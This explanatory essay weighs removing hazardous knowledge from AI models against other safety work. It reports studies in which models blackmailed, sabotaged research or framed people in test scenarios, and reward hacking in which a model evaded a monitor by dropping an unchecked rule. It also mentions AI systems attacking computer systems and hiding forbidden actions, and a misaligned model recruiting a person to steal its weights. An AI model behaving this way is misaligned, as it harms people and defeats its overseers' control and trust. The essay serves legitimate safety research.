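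It is also unclear whether there is a separate body of cyberattack knowledge to remove. *Beyond Autonomous Attacks*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, describes Mythos as a general-purpose language model that identified and exploited previously unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser. Finding a new flaw means reading code closely and working out what it will do in circumstances its author did not foresee. Developing an exploit means writing a program to an unusual specification. Both draw heavily on general coding skill, which developers work hard to improve because customers pay for it. Neither CSIS nor Epoch AI measures how much of Mythos's ability came from general skill and how much from security material in its training. Filtering out the security material might therefore slow a model down, but a model that programs very well could probably still attack software.

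### Proving software safe

The strongest evidence for keeping the knowledge comes from work on formal verification, which means mathematically proving that a program has a certain property. Such proofs used to take years of expert effort, which made them impractical for most software. In October 2026, Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* reported a collaboration with the company Theorem in which Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. Claude also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

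According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026), the proofs cover 239 places where a fuzz test feeds data into one of the libraries. A fuzz test runs a program on a huge number of generated inputs to see whether any crashes it, but it can try only a tiny fraction of the possibilities. There are about 1.2 × 10²⁴ different 10-byte inputs, and trying them all at a billion tests a second would take about 38 million years. The proofs cover every input under 64 megabytes and establish that the program will finish normally, without crashing, misusing memory or failing one of its own checks.

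A model can't prove that a program never misuses memory without knowing how programs misuse it, and attackers use the same knowledge to look for weaknesses. The proofs cover only the chosen entry points and rely on a simplified model of the computer and its operating system, so they don't make the 123 libraries invulnerable. Attackers can also target unverified software. Defenders will therefore need the ability to write such proofs in many more places, including the volunteer projects that maintain much of the world's open-source code.

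Anthropic and Epoch AI broadly agree that AI's hacking abilities are dangerous. Anthropic holds that AI can now easily find and exploit the bugs in most software and that the standard defences no longer suffice. Epoch AI expects that if abilities like those of Mythos became widely available, defenders would have to fix flaws much faster to prevent a large rise in successful attacks. This danger is a reason to restrict who can use the strongest models, as Anthropic does with Mythos. It is a weaker reason to remove the ability from the weights, because defenders would lose it too, while attackers could turn to another model that still had it. However, restricting access is harder than in biology, because a developer can vet a few thousand virologists more easily than millions of programmers.

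### What the WMDP scores show

Li and colleagues' 2024 results don't show removal doing worse on the cybersecurity part of WMDP than on the biology part, as one might expect if cybersecurity knowledge is harder to separate from honest work. The table, calculated from these results, shows the share of each model's lead over the 25% expected from guessing that RMU removed. The WMDP columns show intended losses, and the MMLU columns show damage to ordinary exam subjects.

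| Model | WMDP biology | WMDP cybersecurity | MMLU virology | MMLU computer security |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr-7B | 84% | 83% | 97% | 50% |
| Yi-34B | 89% | 84% | all | 64% |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 82% | 79% | 63% | 40% |

RMU removed nearly as large a share of the models' lead over guessing in cybersecurity as in biology, and it did less damage to the neighbouring exam subject. But that lead was only about half as large in cybersecurity to begin with, at 19 to 27 points compared with 39 to 50 in biology. More importantly, the exams are multiple-choice, and no question requires a model to write or repair a program. A model that guesses on WMDP's cybersecurity questions might still program well enough to attack software, or it might have become a worse programmer, and neither exam would show which.

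Retraining results are also mixed. Retraining restored slightly more of the cybersecurity knowledge than of the biology knowledge with Xiao and colleagues' best method, but clearly less of it in Jin and colleagues' public versions. Exam scores therefore neither support nor refute the case for treating cybersecurity as harder, which rests on how attackers and defenders use a model.

### Conflicts with other safety work

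Besides its drawbacks for honest users, removal can interfere with other safety measures. Barez and colleagues describe several such conflicts. They argue that most of these are possible but did not measure them.

A model may be unable to recognise a danger it has forgotten. Without a detailed understanding of security flaws, for instance, it may fail to notice and avoid them in the code it writes. Forgetting could then make ordinary software less safe, even if no attacker ever used the model. The evidence on refusals is more reassuring. *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering* found that models could still learn to refuse questions about the medical content filtered from their training data. Refusing a whole subject requires only a rough sense of what the subject is, not the detailed knowledge needed to spot a flaw in a program.

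Damage can also accumulate. Developers will keep discovering new things that they want a model to forget, and each round of unlearning starts from a model that earlier rounds have weakened. Zephyr-7B lost about 3% of its lead over guessing on MMLU after RMU. If it lost another 3% in each further round, ten rounds would remove about a quarter of that lead. Barez and colleagues raise the possibility of handling requests in batches, which might avoid some of this loss but would leave newly discovered hazards in the model while the developer waited.

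Barez and colleagues also suggest that a model may compensate for lost knowledge by reaching the same result in an unusual way, which monitors trained on the usual way would be less likely to catch. They add that repeated cycles of unlearning and retraining may make a model resistant to later changes, including those its developer needs to make for safety. They demonstrate neither effect in a large language model, so their suggestions are better reasons to test for these effects than to expect them.

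Their last concern is that safety techniques may weaken one another or add up to a larger loss of ability. *Probing knowledge recovery in unlearned models* describes a clear case, in which a model lost its refusals through unlearning. But when O'Brien and colleagues applied circuit breaking to their filtered models, the models resisted some attacks better than with either safeguard alone, and their scores on the other tests stayed about the same.

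## Why researchers who fear misaligned goals rank it low

Suppose a developer removes every hazardous fact about virology from a model, and no retraining can bring any of it back. Someone who mainly fears misuse would count this as a success, but someone who mainly fears misalignment could agree that the removal worked and still think the model about as dangerous as before, because its goals have not changed.

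A capable model with bad goals might look up the removed facts or work them out from what it still knows. It might also cause harm without them, through programming, planning or persuasion. Barez and colleagues similarly doubt that removing selected knowledge can correct a model's values.

How much removal helps depends on the attacker. A novice who asks a chatbot for a dangerous protocol relies on it for the knowledge that removal takes away, but a misaligned model has skills of its own and can use any method of attack that removal hasn't blocked.

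Some invented numbers show how much this matters. Let g be the chance that a model has bad goals, n the number of separate ways it could cause a catastrophe, and p the chance that each would succeed. If the ways are independent, the risk is

g × (1 − (1 − p)ⁿ)

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of having misaligned goals and, if it does, ten independent routes to causing harm, each with a 10% chance of working. The risk of harm is then 13.0%. Removing the knowledge that one route needs lowers it to 12.3%, while training that halves the chance of misaligned goals lowers it to 6.5%. But if only two routes exist, the risk starts at 3.8%, and closing one cuts it to 2.0%, almost the same as halving the chance of misaligned goals would.

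People who make this argument therefore assume that a capable model has many workable routes to catastrophe, which could be wrong. The formula also treats all catastrophes as equal. If an engineered pandemic would be far deadlier than anything else a model could cause, blocking that route does more good than counting routes suggests.

### Where Google DeepMind puts removal

*An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025) describes Google DeepMind's plans for preventing severe harm from artificial general intelligence, meaning systems that at least match the 99th percentile of skilled adults on a wide range of non-physical tasks. It sorts the risks partly by whether the person or the AI has bad intentions, because the two cases need different defenses. Its summary assigns measures as follows.

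| | Misuse | Misalignment |
|---|---|---|
| Adversary | The user | The AI system |
| Measures in the model | Refusal training, removal of dangerous capabilities | Better human oversight of training, training on a wider range of situations |
| Measures around the model | Watching for abuse by users, restricting who has access | Watching what the model does, restricting what it can reach |

Removal appears only in the misuse column, and Shah and colleagues have reservations about it even there. They would ideally remove a dangerous capability entirely, but they say this has proved technically difficult and might damage beneficial uses too much to be practical. Their gold standard is that restoring a capability should take about as many resources as creating it in a model that never had it. They add that partial methods requiring fewer resources could still help, mainly with closed models.

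That standard guarantees less than it seems to. A model trained on filtered data meets it automatically because it never developed the capability, yet Maiwald and colleagues spent less than $80 on computing to teach a filtered protein model what it had missed. When a capability costs little to train into a model, restoring it after even perfect removal also costs little.

The misalignment half of the plan does include a section on suppressing biases towards misalignment that come from pretraining, but these are tendencies, not hazardous facts. Shah and colleagues also warn that misuse and misalignment can combine. For example, a misaligned system might recruit a malicious person to help it steal its own weights. In that case, Shah and colleagues would use the measures against both dangers. Removing hazardous knowledge could matter here, because neither the person nor the model would have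 it.

### Facts and tendencies

The argument also implies that removal methods will fail on a model's tendencies. Stephen Casper, who posts as scasper, hoped in 2023 that developers could remove both facts, such as the steps for making a weapon, and tendencies, such as dishonesty. Later experiments suggest that tendencies are harder to filter out than facts.

O'Brien and colleagues discuss two 2025 studies that removed toxic and other harmful text from pretraining data. Both found that, after safety training, the filtered models were sometimes easier to trick with certain prompts than models trained on unfiltered data. When O'Brien's team attacked one set of these models, the filtered ones did not consistently resist fine-tuning better than the unfiltered ones, and they were also vulnerable to prompts containing examples of the unwanted behaviour. By contrast, the team's own biology models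 withstood 10,000 steps of hostile training.

The toxicity researchers suggested that a model must understand harmful behaviour to avoid it. O'Brien and colleagues think this is true only of tendencies that don't require precise knowledge, such as toxicity or a willingness to help with harmful requests, and not of scientific facts. A filter can plausibly catch every mention of an unusual alloy's melting point, which may appear in only a handful of papers, but rudeness appears in novels, forums and film scripts, so a model will learn what it looks like whatever the filter removes. This explanation fits the results, but O'Brien and colleagues offer it as a hypothesis, and nobody has tested it by comparing the effects of filtering out facts and filtering out tendencies in otherwise identical models.

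A commenter on Casper's post had made the related point that a model should ideally stop deceiving people but still understand deception, so that it could notice when a user was deceiving it. The commenter preferred to label bad behaviour in the pretraining text instead of deleting it, then have the model imitate only the good behaviour. Labelling worked better than filtering in an experiment the commenter cited, though another commenter pointed out that the model tested had only 124 million weights.

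### When deleting the examples doesn't help

Filtering can also fail later in training. In supervised fine-tuning, a model learns to imitate example answers, often written by another model called the teacher. In June 2026, Google DeepMind's language model interpretability team reported that most safety-relevant traits of Gemini models seemed to come from pretraining combined with supervised fine-tuning, rather than from later stages. The team did not extend the claim to other companies' models. If the team is right about Gemini, the obvious remedy is to delete the example answers that show a bad trait.

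In a follow-up post, the same team at Google DeepMind explains why this often works poorly. They studied three traits of Gemini 3 Flash: expressing distress when repeatedly told it is wrong, doubting that the year is really 2026, and committing blackmail in a highly contrived test. They took 10,000 prompts from the training data of Olmo, an open model without these traits, and paired them with answers from different teacher models. The trained model blackmailed and doubted the date when Gemini 3.1 Pro had written the answers, but largely stopped doing both when it learned from Olmo's original answers, which other models had written. The distress depended more on the prompts than on the teacher.

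The team then looked for the examples that caused the traits. In 734 of the 10,000 cases, Gemini's answer or Olmo's mentioned a date. Using Gemini's answers for those prompts and Olmo's for all the others was enough to produce the date confusion, and the reverse mixture prevented it. A set of 540 role-playing prompts worked the same way for blackmail. But when the team deleted either set of prompts and kept Gemini's answers to the rest, the traits hardly changed.

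Replacing the examples removed the behaviour, but deleting them did not. The researchers list seven possible explanations without settling on one. Milder versions of the trait may survive in the remaining answers, or the model may infer from all the answers together what kind of assistant it should be and fill in the rest. Either would explain why a tendency is harder to delete than a fact, since evidence of the tendency is spread across the data.

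The experiments covered one company's models and three traits, and the team calls them informal. The team also filtered the fine-tuning data, not the pretraining data that O'Brien and colleagues filtered. The comparison with Olmo is complicated too, because Olmo almost never recognised that it had a chance to blackmail anyone, so its good behaviour in that test probably reflects a lack of ability rather than good intentions.

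### Teaching better behaviour instead

Researchers who want to change what a model tends to do have more direct methods than removing knowledge. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tried several on older versions of Claude, Anthropic's model. They tested the model in fictional scenarios that gave it a goal and an unethical way to reach it, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. The table shows how often Claude Sonnet 4 took the unethical option after different kinds of further training.

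| Further training | Amount of text | Misaligned behaviour |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 22% |
| Similar dilemmas in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, with answers that explain the ethical reasons | about 29 million tokens | about 3% |
| The same, with more examples | about 85 million tokens | about 1% |
| Advice to users who face ethical dilemmas themselves | 3 million tokens | about 1% |

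Training on the advice conversations matched the best result with about 1/28 of the text, although the conversations looked much less like the test. It also did best on a broader automated audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on dilemmas like those in the test improved the test score but not the held-out audit measures. Kutasov and colleagues consider such training risky because it hides the symptom and makes the underlying problem harder to detect.

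They trace the misbehaviour mainly to gaps in safety training. In situations this training did not cover, Claude fell back on what pretraining had taught it about how AI characters behave, much of it from science fiction. Sonnet 4 misbehaved more often when the scenario gave the AI a name other than Claude. In another experiment, documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should act and why) and stories about admirable AIs cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%.

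Kutasov and colleagues added better stories but did not test deleting the ones about rogue machines, which someone who favours filtering might recommend, so their results don't show which works better. The Gemini experiments give some reason to expect adding to work better than deleting, though they concern a different stage of training.

Teaching models good behaviour remains an unsolved problem despite these results. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026), from the Anthropic team that studies the inner workings of models, reports that alignment training often generalizes poorly and that efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. It also mentions incidents in which Claude and other AI systems attacked real people's computer systems and tried to cover up actions they were not allowed to take. Removing hazardous knowledge offers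 little help against such incidents because they draw on cybersecurity skill, where that knowledge is hardest to separate from ordinary programming.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-Characterized Alignment Failures*, are more optimistic. They had AI agents built on Claude Opus 4.8 design further training to reduce ten known failures, including deception, flattery and giving in to trick prompts. The best methods reduced the failures, and the improvement carried over to a benchmark the agents had not trained against, to longer conversations and to models up to 4.7 times larger. These methods also beat those that 28 experienced researchers devised in up to eight hours each.

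The two accounts are compatible because Chen, Wen and Kirchner chose failures that public benchmarks already measure, and an improvement carries over more easily from one test of deception to another than from a set of conversations to everything a model might do. Even this limited success gives researchers worried about goals a reason to rank training above removal, because training at least changes the goals.

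### Deleting a behaviour the model has just learned

One recent experiment shows that a removal method can affect a model's behaviour as well as its knowledge. The experiment involved reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earns a high score. If the scoring has a flaw, the model may learn to exploit it, which researchers call reward hacking.

Ward, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Routing Localizes and Removes Unintended Behaviors in RL*, used a game in which the player combines given numbers to reach a target. With 2, 3 and 7 and a target of 27, one answer is (2 + 7) × 3. The model had to return its answer and a small program to check it, and it got full marks if the answer passed its own check. It could cheat by returning a check that accepted anything, allowed numbers to be reused (so that 3 × 3 × 3 would count), or tested an easier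 puzzle.

To imitate the blind spots of real monitors, the team used one that recognised only checks that accept any answer. Without a countermeasure, Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model, learned to return such checks on most attempts. When the team penalised flagged attempts, the model stopped returning such checks, but on about 26% of attempts it began leaving out the rule that each number be used once. A developer relying on the monitor could have concluded that the model no longer cheated.

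The team's own method, GRAFT, uses the monitor to decide which neurons each attempt changes, and never to change the score. It adds two sets of new neurons to the model, one of them removable, and keeps the original weights fixed. Flagged attempts change only the removable set, while unflagged attempts change both. Alongside the game, the model practises programming problems that it cannot cheat on, with the removable neurons switched off, so that the remaining ones learn to work alone. The developer then deletes the removable neurons. GRAFT applies the same principle as selective gradient masking, but to a habit instead of an area of knowledge.

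Before the deletion, the model returned worthless checks on up to 38% of attempts. Afterwards, it almost never cheated in any way, including ways the monitor could not detect. On a version of the game with no opportunity to cheat, it solved about 16 percentage points more puzzles than it had before training. When the team added and deleted the same neurons but let every attempt change both sets, the model still cheated about 22% of the time, so the improvement came from the routing. In a larger test, the team used GRAFT to train Qwen3-32B on coding transcripts that included reward hacking. The resulting model never cheated, even when prompts encouraged it to, and it solved as many tasks as a model trained on perfectly filtered data.

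The result counts against the claim that removal can never affect a model's tendencies. But the method works only on behaviour that a model learns while the removable neurons are in place, and the monitor must detect at least some of it. A goal that a model absorbed in pretraining would be stored in the original weights, which GRAFT does not change. Cheating at a number game is also very different from the hidden, general goals that worry many alignment researchers, who might not know what a monitor should look for.

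### What missing knowledge does to a model with bad goals

Removing knowledge may limit what a model can do in pursuit of its goals, even if it doesn't change them. Experiments by Deeb and Roger showed that existing methods mostly fail to remove real-world facts, but Roger argues that better methods would make it harder for badly motivated models to do serious harm, though not for superintelligent ones.

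The case for removing knowledge is strongest for closed models, because their developers control what the models can search, and for information that a model can't work out by reasoning alone, such as the result of an unpublished measurement.

A model might still work out other missing information, but it would have to spend time reasoning. A commenter on scasper's post suggested that this could be an advantage, because a model that has to reason step by step in writing is easier to monitor than one that simply recalls the answer. The advantage is shrinking as models get better at working out answers without writing down their reasoning. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better at this than earlier Claude models, and that OpenAI found the written reasoning of GPT-6 Astra less useful for monitoring than that of GPT-5.6 Sol.

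Removal could also help a developer make a safety case, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Shah and colleagues describe one kind of safety case based on the system being unable to cause severe harm even if it tried. It applies to both misuse and misalignment because it does not depend on anybody's intentions. In 2025, they considered it appropriate for the models of the time but warned that it might soon stop applying.

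Lasting removal might let developers argue for longer that a model is safe because it is unable to cause harm. According to O'Brien and colleagues, several researchers hold that a model's resistance to many kinds of tampering would be strong evidence that it lacks the mechanisms for a harmful behaviour. Evidence of inability is also easier to trust than evidence of good intentions, because a model with bad goals could behave well whenever it suspects a test but cannot produce a fact it doesn't have. It could still pretend not to know a fact, so a developer should try to train the knowledge back in and not rely on exam questions alone.

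However, an inability argument has to cover every way the model could cause severe harm, and each removal covers only one subject. Thomas Kwa, another commenter on Casper's post, proposed that developers should eventually remove almost every capability they can without unacceptable damage, starting with those whose removal would limit how much harm an AI could do. This would produce a narrow model that does one job. Developers could make a convincing safety case for it, but companies compete to sell general-purpose models, and the skills that make those models useful are the same ones that would give a misaligned model many ways to cause harm.

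### How priorities follow from the threat

An obedient model is a solution to misalignment, but it will also obey someone with bad intentions. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025), in *Misalignment or misuse?*, argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse for this reason. They regard both misalignment and misuse as severe dangers, and they think alignment methods without this drawback are possible in principle. If they are right, removing hazardous knowledge would become more valuable as models become better aligned, because it limits what an obedient model can do for a malicious user.

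In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (2025), Evan Hubinger, an Anthropic researcher who posts as evhub, considers most current language models pretty well aligned but remains very worried about future ones. Someone who shares that view has little reason to rank removal highly, because the models they fear most will be the best at working out missing facts. Removal looks more useful to someone worried about what a chatbot could tell a novice next year, because a novice is less able to fill the gap and may be stopped by a single missing fact.

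There is little data on how researchers rank removal. In *Expert Survey*, O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025) surveyed 53 specialists between December 2024 and March 2025 for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy. (Joe O'Brien, who led the survey, is not the Kyle O'Brien of *Deep Ignorance*.) Respondents rated areas of technical research in which they had expertise from 1 to 5 on whether solving the area's main problems would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm (more than 100 deaths or $10 billion in damage), and on whether an extra $10 million over two years would bring significant progress. Multiplying the two averages gave each area a score out of 25.

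| Research area | Rank of 76 | Reducing harm | Progress for $10 million | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 1 | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 |
| Testing for chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear capabilities | 2 | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 |
| Testing for deception, scheming and related abilities | 3 | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 |
| Limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, starting in pretraining | 62 | 3.60 | 2.80 | 10.08 |
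| Targeted changes to model behaviour, including unlearning | 67 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 9.00 |

Only four or five people rated each of the two areas that involve removal. If one of the four who judged the importance of targeted changes had given a score two points higher, the area would have risen from 67th to 62nd, still near the bottom. But so few ratings are weak evidence of what the field as a whole thinks. The targeted changes area also covers more than hazardous knowledge, including adjusting a model's answers to follow its developer's rules.

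The ranking does not show that fear of misalignment pushes removal down the list, because some methods for aligning models also did badly. Ten people rated reinforcement learning with feedback from another AI, and it came 69th, below unlearning. Near the top, tests for weapons-related capabilities and for deception scored almost the same. The respondents seem to have favoured measuring dangers of both kinds over any particular way of reducing them. Similarly, for the first two years, the survey team recommends that funders support independent tests for dangerous capabilities, better tools for overseeing AI systems and test environments for groups of agents, and it does not mention removal.

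The respondents also disagreed sharply about whether money would help. For limiting models' ability to perform harmful tasks, the five ratings of likely progress averaged 2.8 with a variance of 2.70, among the widest spreads in the survey. Five whole-number ratings can produce those figures only if nobody chose the neutral score of 3. The survey closed five months before O'Brien and colleagues published *Deep Ignorance*, so none of the five had seen its evidence for filtering pretraining data.
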